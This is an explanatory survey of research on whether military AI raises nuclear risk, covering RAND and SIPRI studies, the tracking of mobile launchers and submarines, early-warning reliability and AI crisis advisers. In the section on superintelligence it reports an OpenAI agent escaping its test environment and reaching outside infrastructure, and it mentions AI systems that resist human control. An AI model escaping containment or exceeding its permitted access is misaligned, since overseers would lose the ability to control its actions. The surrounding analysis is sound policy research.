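# Research on artificial intelligence and nuclear strategic stability

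## The researchers and their idea of strategic stability

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear strategic stability ask whether military uses of AI make nuclear war more or less likely. Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate a crisis or race for more arms. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and all eight that admit to having them treat AI as a priority. The researchers want to know how this affects a peace that depends on each side's confidence that it can retaliate.

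According to *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), scholars of nuclear weapons began to study AI in growing numbers in 2017. By then, machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them, had advanced rapidly. Most later work starts from studies by two institutions. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit American research organisation, published Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute, followed with four volumes in 2019 and 2020. SIPRI (2025) cites work from both institutions, along with James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) and a report from the European Leadership Network, a security-policy organisation in London.

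### Deterrence and the second strike

Geist and Lohn define deterrence as a state's threat to strike back, meant to keep an adversary from attacking that state or its allies. A nuclear threat deters only if the state could still carry it out after being attacked, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. This requires that enough weapons survive the attack and that someone can order their use.

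Nuclear weapons survive an attack largely by being hidden. Accurate missiles can destroy weapons in fixed silos, so the major powers put many of theirs on submarines or on mobile launchers, vehicles that carry a missile by road or rail and move to avoid being found. The order to fire depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that detect attacks, inform leaders and carry their orders. NC3 includes warning satellites and the radio links to submarines. The two main worries about AI are therefore that it might find the hidden weapons or that it might corrupt the information and advice on which leaders act.

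When both rivals have a secure second strike, any all-out attack ends with the destruction of both societies, a condition called mutual assured destruction. Geist, a historian of Russia, and Lohn, an engineer, stress that it was never a strategy and that both superpowers hoped to escape it. It also left the United States with a problem in Europe, where the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional army. If Washington could threaten only all-out nuclear war, a Soviet invasion would have forced it to choose between capitulation and its own destruction. American planners therefore developed the doctrine of assured retaliation, under which the United States promised a response scaled to the provocation.

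That doctrine needed large and varied forces, because allies are harder to convince than enemies. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, thought that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed ninety-five per cent. The arsenal comforted Europeans but alarmed Soviet leaders, who suspected that the Americans wanted to be able to disarm them in a first strike. Nuclear strategy therefore also has to convince adversaries that they are safe as long as they refrain from provocation, which Geist and Lohn call reassurance.

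### Three kinds of stability and how they conflict

Geist and Lohn divide strategic stability into three kinds by timescale. First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability holds when leaders in a confrontation, such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, can manage it without escalating towards nuclear use. Arms-race stability holds over years, when neither side has a military advantage that the other must rush to offset.

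A measure that improves one of these can ruin another. Suppose a state builds a computer that fires all its missiles as soon as its sensors register a nuclear attack. The strategist Herman Kahn imagined such "doomsday machines" in the late 1950s to illustrate how not to conduct nuclear strategy. The machine is close to ideal for deterring a surprise attack, because it would retaliate even if the state's leaders died, hesitated or lost contact with their forces.

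In a crisis, both sides move nuclear forces to show resolve, sensors pick up unusual activity, and a ship might sink or a single missile might go astray. Leaders need time to find out what happened, and they need to be able to back down. The same machine would prevent both and turn an ambiguous event into a full nuclear exchange. This would be an extreme case of inadvertent escalation, a step towards nuclear war that results from actions not intended to cause it. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic system late in the Cold War but settled for one that could not launch missiles without a human decision.

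Arms-race stability conflicts with the other two more slowly, because a rival may see a retaliatory weapon as an offensive one. In 2015 Russian television showed a design for Status-6, later called Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with an enormous warhead. Geist and Lohn think Russian planners probably wanted a last-ditch second strike that American missile defences could not stop, but Western observers saw the drone as a doomsday bomb.

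Other researchers divide the concept differently. Boulanin and colleagues use only crisis stability and arms-race stability, and count any incentive to launch first under crisis stability. Sethi (2026), writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, likewise describes the fear of a "splendid first strike", one that escapes retaliation, as a source of crisis instability. RAND's finer division is more useful for judging AI because it shows that a faster warning system or a more automatic response can help in one situation and harm in another.

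The definitions also explain why the researchers see AI as a threat to stability without proof that it could win a nuclear war. Geist and Lohn argue that strategic stability fails much earlier, as soon as AI casts doubt on the credibility of retaliation at some level of conflict. For example, an American system for finding a small nuclear power's mobile launchers might leave Russia's deterrent intact but still make Russian leaders wonder what its next version could find.

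### RAND's workshops

Geist and Lohn based their study on three workshops that RAND held in 2017, with gifts from RAND's supporters and its own operating income paying for the work. The workshops looked ahead to 2040. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica on 1 May. They worked on the premise that the geopolitical future is easier to foresee than the future of AI, so they began with four political scenarios:

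- Russia gains a clear lead in strategic nuclear arms after the New START treaty collapses.
- China builds its arsenal up to parity with the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons and succeeds in making an invading Indian force withdraw.
- A collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China.

The group then filled in each side's forces and sensors and looked for uses of AI that a nuclear state might want.

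Nineteen people attended the San Francisco workshop on 25 May, including prominent AI researchers and experts from the national nuclear weapons laboratories. They discussed whether AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces, whether it should advise leaders in a crisis, and what people who want to restrain AI could learn from arms control. A subgroup dominated by nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track the forces. A subgroup that included a leading expert on machine-made fakes disagreed, arguing that the side being tracked could always learn to fool the tracking software. At the final workshop, on 9 June in Arlington, Virginia, 15 people with more policy experience considered these problems, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department.

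The participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could badly damage strategic stability. They disagreed about how and why, even within the same profession, and the exercise's lasting value is its record of those disagreements. The three sessions had only fifty places in total, so they can't be treated as a survey of expert opinion. Geist and Lohn also warn that the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues.

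### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Geist and Lohn sorted the views they heard into three camps.

Complacents think that the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance are too hard for AI. They believe that even by 2040 no algorithm will be able to make up for missing data or reliably tell a launcher from a decoy. They suspect that judging when to escalate is harder still, because a computer that did it better than people would have to outperform them at nearly everything. If they are right, AI would bring somewhat more efficiency and transparency but leave the balance unchanged.

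Alarmists think AI could do enough of these tasks to be dangerous, and many of them would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. Some had worked on earlier attempts to write such algorithms and were uneasy about how badly they performed. Alarmists also argue that the technology need not work well to be dangerous. A state that merely believes its rival can track its launchers may build more weapons or feel pressure to fire before it loses them. RAND's calculation on mobile launchers illustrates this, since it suggests that AI could track them well enough to frighten a rival but not well enough to be relied on.

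Subversionists start from the fact that an adversary can hack a machine learning system, poison the data from which it learns, or feed it inputs designed to mislead it. This vulnerability can strengthen or weaken stability. If a state is confident that it can fool the software used to find its missiles, it can worry less about a first strike, which restores first-strike stability. But a state may also decide that a surprise attack would succeed because it is confident of fooling its enemy's warning software. The same concern applies to RAND's example of an AI adviser to leaders in a crisis.

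Complacents and Alarmists could both be right, because Complacents are mostly making a claim about engineering and Alarmists about governments. The tracking system might fail while fear of it still does damage. The main question is whether states respond to what a rival's AI can do or to what they imagine it can do. Geist and Lohn lean towards the second view. Russia's long anxiety about American missile defence is decent evidence for them, because the technology has never performed as well as Russia feared.

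### SIPRI's regional project

SIPRI set out to test whether the answer differs by region. Over two years, with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, it held regional workshops in Stockholm, Beijing and Colombo and a cross-regional one in New York. The regional workshops led to three collections of essays, all titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Boulanin (2019) edited the volume on the Euro-Atlantic area, Saalman (2019) the one on East Asia and Topychkanov (2020) the one on South Asia. The 14 contributors to the Euro-Atlantic volume included political scientists, United Nations disarmament officials, an analyst of air power and a specialist in mathematical optimisation.

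The Euro-Atlantic contributors worried most about armed forces that overrate their own technology. They argued that machine learning was brittle and could fail badly when conditions differed slightly from its training data. They also feared misperception, since nobody can count or photograph software as they can missiles. Several thought that AI worsens old dangers more than it creates new ones, so old remedies such as lower alert levels would still help.

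In East Asia, the discussion centred on inequality between states. Many experts there thought AI could help a weaker state make up for a small arsenal or poor early warning, but they equally feared that it would entrench the lead of stronger states. One Chinese participant in Beijing said American advances might turn China's second strike into a "third strike". Successive attacks would leave China no chance to retaliate, the participant argued, so it would have to take countermeasures in advance. The remark is serious because China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. Saalman also observes that some of the fullest proposals for arms control came from Japan and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons but have neighbours that do.

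South Asian contributors were less worried about the near future and less sure that the concepts fit their region. India and Pakistan had fielded little military AI, and the volume's contributors did not expect it to cause a nuclear war there in the foreseeable future, although most thought it could affect stability. Indian authors often reject "South Asia" as the frame because it suits Pakistan's focus on India and leaves out China, the threat India fears most. A Cold War model of two rivals is hard to apply to three countries. The evidence is also limited. Topychkanov notes that researchers in both countries tend to avoid studying how their own weapons might come into use, since this could look like exposing national vulnerabilities.

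The final report of June 2020 drew the regional work together and surveyed the eight declared nuclear powers. It left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Boulanin and colleagues found possible uses for machine learning in almost every part of a nuclear force, from early warning to weapon guidance. They expected it to be adopted, but considered it unclear when, how and by whom. Because governments had published very little about their plans, much of the analysis relied on inference.

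The report's main finding on stability is that AI tends to destabilise when it widens a gap between rivals, because the weaker side loses faith in its deterrent. AI that narrows a gap, or that gives two equal rivals better warning and safer weapons, may have the opposite effect. The harm can also begin before the technology arrives, because a state that expects to fall behind might rush untested AI into service, enlarge its arsenal, drop a no-first-use pledge, raise its alert level or automate its launch procedures. Boulanin and colleagues nevertheless found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, and judged that political tension, poor communication and misread signals would matter at least as much. Their recommendations therefore begin with awareness and transparency and end with agreed limits on AI in nuclear forces.

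### A wider circle of institutions

Later projects have focused on particular states and systems. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reported on a European Leadership Network project that examined how the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) use and want to use AI in NC3. Saltini also laid the basis for a framework that ranks types of AI model by risk. The US State Department helped fund the project, so one of the five governments under study was also a sponsor. Carnegie again funded SIPRI when Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) returned to the subject in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*.

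Pugwash, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning organisation of scientists, contributes mainly by bringing together people who would not otherwise meet. It did so twice in July 2026, at a consultation in Rome and at an assembly of Nobel laureates near the city. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records a similar meeting in Washington that February, held in partnership with the Future of Life Institute. AI companies and AI safety groups now take part in meetings that were once attended largely by nuclear specialists.

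### The question RAND set aside

The founding studies left the most powerful kind of AI out of their analysis. Geist and Lohn wrote that superintelligence, a machine intellect far surpassing the human one, had only "limited relevance" to nuclear warfare. They reasoned that a benevolent superintelligence would save humanity from nuclear war and a hostile one would have many ways to kill besides nuclear strikes, so strategists would have nothing left to do in either case. SIPRI's Euro-Atlantic contributors told policymakers not to worry about systems that teach themselves to resist human control, and the final report covered only narrow AI, programs that work reliably only on the tasks for which engineers designed them.

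AI progress has since reopened the question. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose, and the specialists at Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) were concerned with civilian models that armed forces can adapt for intelligence analysis. AI systems that resist control are also no longer found only in films. A commentary from the European Leadership Network discusses an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. As the commentary makes clear, the incident does not show that such a model could break into nuclear command systems, but it does make the advice to ignore the problem harder to defend. The Complacents' position is also weaker, to the extent that it assumed general machine competence was far off.

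RAND's reasoning also covers the world before and after superintelligence but not the period when states are approaching it, a gap that was easier to overlook in 2018. While one state drew ahead, its rivals would still have their arsenals. By Geist and Lohn's own argument about perceptions, stability would be at risk if those rivals merely believed that their second strike was about to become worthless.

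## Whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces

Strategists call attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, counterforce. To disarm a nuclear rival this way with the help of AI, a state would have to find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, track them continuously, and destroy nearly all of them before they moved or fired. Before attacking, it would also have to be confident that it could do all this. AI helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

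### Finding and following launchers on land

Crews hide mobile launchers under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and can move them at night or under cloud. Machine learning is well suited to finding them, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, they said that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so photographs for training image-recognition software are easy to find. Even if the software couldn't pinpoint every launcher, it could narrow down their locations and so shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard, perhaps by orders of magnitude.

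But software can't recognise a launcher that no sensor has recorded. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, examined the size of the gaps in coverage. Satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, conditions that occur over land about 30% of the time. Using hourly weather data for 2021, Fetter and Sankaran found that four American submarine and bomber bases were all visible at the same time for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

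Radar works at night and through cloud, but radar satellites used to cost too much. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a constellation of 21 military radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20–40% of the time. Since then the Finnish company ICEYE has launched radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million each. Each covers roughly a hundredth as much ground as one of the larger satellites would have, so about 2,100 of them could match the search rate of the 21 large ones for very roughly $10–20 billion. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently, so missing data is becoming less of an obstacle on land.

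Combining sensors also helps the attacker. According to *The Future of Intelligence*, an article in the security trade publication The Cipher Brief, darkness, weather and camouflage offer less protection when an enemy combines radar with camera images, because the hider then has to defeat every sensor at once. Even with patchy satellite coverage, an attacker who spots crews preparing to leave their bases could be tempted to strike before the launchers disperse.

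Disguise may be the defender's best countermeasure. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose launch vehicle looked like a common lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran argue that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. Decoys, by contrast, give the software too many launchers to follow. A state could also set up hundreds of fake radio transmitters for each real one and use generative AI to make their signals convincing.

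Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, likewise expect states to try to defeat surveillance of their nuclear forces. They cite protesters in Hong Kong who dazzled surveillance cameras with handheld lasers in 2019, and suggest that states could spoof reconnaissance systems in a similar way or poison the data that trains them. They say only that AI-enabled surveillance, combined with swarms of drones and very fast weapons, could put mobile missiles and submarines at "some additional risk".

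### Finding submarines at sea

Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies rely mainly on sound. But only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it on the way. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater, and commercial shipping is making the ocean noisier.

AI could search for submarines by finding faint patterns in combined data from sonar, detectors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field around it, and satellite radar scans for surface wakes. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the sensors found. Winter-Levy doubts that this would make the oceans transparent. Most underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and a full network would need sensors in waters where the enemy could sabotage them. A defender could also mislead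 the network by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

Researchers disagree most directly about wakes. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that satellite radar can detect a moving submarine's wake in certain conditions, and that a large constellation could use this to sweep the oceans. Fetter and Sankaran write that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10–20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it, but that the radar's resolution is about ten times worse when it scans a wide area. They add that a submarine moving at five knots, 100 metres down, produces no detectable surface waves.

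Fetter and Sankaran seem to have the stronger argument, because a missile submarine on patrol has good reason to stay slow and deep. Radar has improved greatly since the 1987 study they rely on, by the naval analyst Tom Stefanick, but even a better radar can detect a submarine this way only if it produces a wave. Pimpale also suggests a constellation of laser satellites that could find even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface. He acknowledges that the laser search would require clear weather, that both kinds of satellite would reveal positions only temporarily, and that continuous tracking would depend on underwater drones, which he expects AI to improve.

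Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy notes that this advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike, and that the Soviets eventually adapted. He also cites more recent work by Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least the next 20 years.

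### Hitting a target that moves

Finding a mobile launcher is of little use if it drives away before the weapon lands. Suppose a launcher can travel at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction. Ten minutes after the last sighting, it could be anywhere within about seven kilometres, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area would be less than six square kilometres.

Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model that combines this problem with the limits of sensors, image processing and weapons. With a ten-minute flight time, an attacker needs three 475-kiloton W88 warheads to cover one mobile launcher, or five 100-kiloton W76s. The United States carries both types on submarine-launched missiles. Covering 100 launchers would require 300 W88s or 500 W76s, in addition to any warheads aimed at silos, and each convincing decoy would require another three or five.

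Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby change the result, because one or two are enough to destroy each launcher. From closer still, with flight times of a few minutes, even conventional munitions might be enough. Geist and Lohn consider this especially destabilising because a threat to use conventional weapons is much easier to believe. Trinkunas and Lin point out that an attacker might also gamble that the victim would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even one that had destroyed much of its arsenal.

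AI could help a weapon correct its course in flight. Geist and Lohn think the weapon would need extremely sophisticated guidance in the last stage of flight to reduce the numbers much. Their model therefore leads to the proposal that nuclear powers agree, with verification, to keep weapons suited to such a strike beyond a certain distance from mobile launchers. Otherwise, the arrival of these weapons nearby could persuade the defender that it must use its missiles or lose them. The attacker would also feel pressure, because its chance to strike might last only minutes.

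One advantage of the proposal is that inspectors can count and locate missiles, which they can't do with software. It would be hard to apply between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, or to cruise missiles on ships and submarines. It also wouldn't stop every fast attack. Pimpale notes that a ballistic missile fired from a submarine on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. But in RAND's model, an attacker still needs several warheads per launcher when the flight takes ten minutes, so a limit on basing would remove the way to disarm a rival with the fewest warheads.

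### Being sure in advance

Finally, the attacker needs confidence that the attack will succeed, and small failure rates add up quickly. The table illustrates this for an attack on 100 launchers, assuming that the outcome for each launcher is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | about 0.6% |
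| 99% | 1 | about 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 90% |

An attacker that could destroy each launcher in a large arsenal with 95% reliability, far better than anyone has shown to be possible, would still almost certainly face retaliation. Against ten launchers, the same reliability would give a 60% chance that none survived. This is one reason to accept SIPRI's June 2025 judgement that large and varied arsenals are likely to stay relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

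The outcomes would not be independent, because one good disguise or one flaw in the tracking software could save many launchers at once. This would change the attacker's odds without making an attack safer. If all the launchers shared the same fate, a 95% success rate would mean a 95% chance of destroying the entire force and a 5% chance that all of it survived. The attacker would have to know before attacking whether its system worked at all. Fetter and Sankaran observe that states may not show their full range of countermeasures in peacetime exercises. The approach to a nuclear war would leave little time to learn about them. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and whether he would be sure enough to attack.

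The certainty an attacker needs depends on how much damage it would accept. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts a strike as successful if it destroys almost all of the enemy's forces and the remainder cannot do unacceptable damage. Most academic specialists argue that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States, so destroying the other nine-tenths would achieve little. The rival school, damage limitation, has long guided American policy. Its supporters see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and hope that a partial capability would make American threats more credible. Advances in AI cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how much loss a government would accept.

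Submarines make it hard for a first strike even to limit the damage from retaliation, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Missile defence might stop a few of the surviving warheads, but they can travel with decoys that cost much less than interceptors. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of studies on these technologies, which together suggest that America's prospects of limiting damage are "poor and declining".

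### Whether a large lead in AI would change the answer

Pimpale's main argument is about money. He lists six tasks for an attacker: prevent the enemy from launching on warning, find and destroy its submarines, find and destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that none of these is physically impossible, but that together they have always cost too much.

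During the Cold War, strategists compared the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the arms race. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. If only one side had such AI, it might pay $100,000 for an interceptor while its rival still paid $1 million for a missile. The side with AI could then afford radar constellations, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

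By Pimpale's own figures, a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of production costs, which include welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale replies that production also involves much desk work and that components are overpriced. For example, a device that a satellite uses to work out its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. A tenfold saving is therefore conceivable, but it is at the optimistic end of the range.

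The argument also assumes that the defender's costs stay the same. Pimpale compares interceptors with missiles and silos, but netting, decoys and faster driving are already cheap and need no advanced AI. *Variable MADness*, a Substack commentary by strategicsimplicity, explains Glaser's view that modest spending on retaliatory forces can offset very large spending on the offensive side. For Pimpale to be right, a lead in AI would also have to overcome the defender's cost advantage, and last long enough for the leading state to build and launch everything it needed.

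Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, but they take the possibility of a sudden lead seriously. They say much depends on whether AI advances faster than a threatened state can adapt. While rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or sensors, they might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. For a dangerous period, their forces could be more exposed than they knew. Even then, a military would need time to test the new capability and rewrite its plans. Its leaders would also have to be willing to use it, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb.

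Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure of the outcome. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner has predicted that still more capable systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right, but they list reasons for doubt. Nuclear weapons use old, simple technology, attackers cannot hack them directly because they are not networked, and physics limits how far a submarine's engine noise carries through churning seawater. They warn against both underrating AI and assuming that an advanced enough system can do anything.

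They add that, if deterrence survives, the winner of a race to AGI still couldn't dictate terms to a nuclear rival on matters of survival but could win proxy wars, a consequence the technical studies tend to miss. A state cannot credibly threaten nuclear war over a conflict that doesn't endanger its existence. The loser of the race could therefore still defend its own territory but would lose influence elsewhere.

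### What the fear of exposure does

Recent events offer some support for Geist and Lohn's argument about perceptions. The two attribute Russia's return to large silo-based missiles, such as the Sarmat, partly to worry that the United States could find its mobile ones. A Sarmat silo would probably not survive an attack without active defences, which pushes Russia towards firing during an attack rather than after it.

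Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found similar fears elsewhere. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia increasingly worry about technology for tracking mobile launchers. In Britain, a House of Lords committee accepted in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Although its rivals expect the United States to be the one exposing hidden forces, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued that the country should acquire road-mobile missiles because AI and better sensors might expose its own submarines.

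There is good evidence that states react to threats against their retaliatory forces before those threats are proven, but much weaker evidence that AI, as distinct from other American advances, has already changed how states arm themselves. SIPRI says China's nuclear build-up is probably linked to concern about American conventional weapons, which SIPRI expects to become more autonomous. China is also improving its early-warning network, and the US government says China may be moving towards launch on warning, which means firing before the attacking warheads land. Su and colleagues note that AI has not yet been directly associated with that effort.

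The reactions also differ in how dangerous they are. More decoys or quieter submarines make a force harder to destroy without hurrying anyone's decision. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the United States could gain time by giving up its fixed land-based missiles and relying on submarines and aircraft, since it could then wait to retaliate until it had verified that nuclear strikes had landed. Larger arsenals, however, feed an arms race. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes this as a likely result of better tracking, because adding missiles is one way to make up for being easier to find.

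Other measures protect a state's ability to retaliate but make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving launchers faster, cutting back on radio contact and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. Goldstein and Salib imagine a weak state threatening to ruin the world's climate by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, and they also foresee more automated retaliation. Pimpale adds that a state falling behind might sabotage its rival's AI training or attack the rival's data centres. He sees little hope of a treaty to prevent all this, since the leading state would give up an advantage and get little in return.

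Launch on warning is the most tempting of these responses for a state with many missiles in silos, because it doesn't require hiding them. Even if an attacker knows where every missile is, the state could launch them before the attack arrives. But it would have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

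## AI in early warning and crisis advice

In 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, chose not to report the attack as real. SIPRI cites the episode to show how much can depend on human judgement. Geist and Lohn use the same false alarm to argue that AI could make warnings more reliable and so make launch on warning less dangerous.

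### What an alarm is worth

An invented example shows how reliable a warning system would have to be. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 days, or about 270 years. Over a million days it would raise, on average, about one true alarm and ten false ones. The probability that an alarm means an attack is therefore:

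0.99 × 0.000001 / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

Raising the detection rate to 100% would leave this figure at about 9%. Cutting false alarms to one in 10 million days would raise it to about 91%, so AI would help most by rejecting false alarms. But engineers would have to watch the system for about 27,000 years to observe that rate. They could test it on simulated days instead, but a simulation includes only the causes of false alarms its designers thought of.

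The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raised that chance to one in a thousand, an alarm from the original system would mean an attack about 99% of the time. Leaders have no data to calculate the chance, so they interpret an alarm using their political judgement of the enemy. If they overestimate the chance of an attack, a false alarm will look almost certainly real.

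Adding a second warning system can help more than improving the first if the two are independent. If each raises a false alarm once in 100,000 days and their errors are unrelated, both will raise one on the same day only once in 10 billion days. The benefit disappears if both rely on the same satellite or the same flawed software. Participants in crisis exercises for Saltini's 2023 study asked for separate warning systems that did not all rely on the same AI data.

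### From the sensor to the leader

When satellites or radars detect a possible launch, operators check the signal before passing it on. Analysts then compare it with other intelligence, staff prepare options, and a leader decides how to respond. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of this process with software that followed fixed rules. According to Saltini, both countries had people check the results because the systems were prone to false alarms. Deep learning, the form of machine learning behind today's leading models, can handle far more varied data than that software, but it is much harder to inspect how it reaches its results.

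AI could help at each stage of early warning and crisis advice. It could screen growing volumes of sensor data, distinguish types of attack and spot launch preparations in satellite images. Analysts could use it to combine reports from many sources and notice unusual movements of troops or supplies, and staff could use it to compare possible responses. Supporters expect fewer human errors because software doesn't get tired, and they hope faster processing would give leaders more time to think.

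In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a Pugwash talk, Lin (2025) expects little benefit from AI's extra speed. Physics limits how soon a sensor can detect an attack, and Lin sees only a marginal benefit in launching more quickly after an order. AI could still shorten the checking between detection and the order, but SIPRI warns that faster warfare may leave leaders with less time overall. Lin also describes a "test tape" problem that AI cannot fix. If someone mistakenly loads a recording of a simulated attack into a warning system, the data look genuine, and only knowledge from outside the system can reveal the mistake.

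*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) identifies four weaknesses in current AI models. The models make confident errors, nobody can fully trace how they reach an answer, attackers can tamper with them in new ways, and their behaviour may not match human values. A model might mistake a natural phenomenon for a missile, and an officer with minutes to respond could not find out why. Developers also have no data from a real nuclear exchange, so they must train models on exercises and simulations. Geist and Lohn point out that human advisers have no experience of a nuclear exchange either.

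Saltini argues that the risk depends on the model's weaknesses, the task it performs, and the human control and backup around it. An image-recognition model used in early warning would be dangerous with no backup, but it could be useful if another system checked it and its developers had largely solved the problems of false outputs and cyberattack. Saltini's rule is that an AI failure must never have catastrophic consequences. This rule is hard to apply because a model outside the nuclear system can also pass errors into it.

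Lin offers a more practical checklist of six conditions that make AI safer to use. The table gives his provisional answers for each function of nuclear command.

| Condition that lowers the risk | Managing forces | Monitoring the situation | Planning | Deciding on nuclear use | Carrying out decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes are relatively low | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Businesses are doing something similar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
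| A person has time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Facts can show whether the output was right | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Operators can separate the AI from the rest of the system | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Safeguards can limit the worst results of a failure | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |

Early warning is part of monitoring, along with following world events and the readiness of forces. Lin answers "yes" to whether monitoring leaves time for review. That is reasonable for intelligence that builds up over weeks, but not for a missile warning that leaves only minutes. Judged on time for review, missile warning belongs with the decision to use nuclear weapons, for which Lin answers "no".

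### AI as an adviser

Geist and Lohn also consider an AI that advises leaders on escalation but has no direct connection to the weapons. They thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of military wargames better than people can. Commanders would then probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers, although success in a game is weak evidence of good judgement in a nuclear crisis. Some people at RAND's workshops were convinced that leaders would never let a computer influence such decisions, while others could easily imagine it. Opinion seemed to divide by age.

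The main danger with an AI adviser, unlike a system for tracking launchers, is that the leaders who use it will overestimate it. An enemy could exploit their trust by behaving misleadingly in peacetime so that the software learns false precedents. The enemy might also find a pattern of launches and trajectories that the software would classify as safe during a real attack. It wouldn't need access to the system for this, and testers can guard only against the tricks they think of.

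Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, would make such errors harder to catch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, expects this bias to be a particular problem in a crisis, when people are under extreme stress and have little time or clear information. He worries that unnoticed errors could then spread from one system to another.

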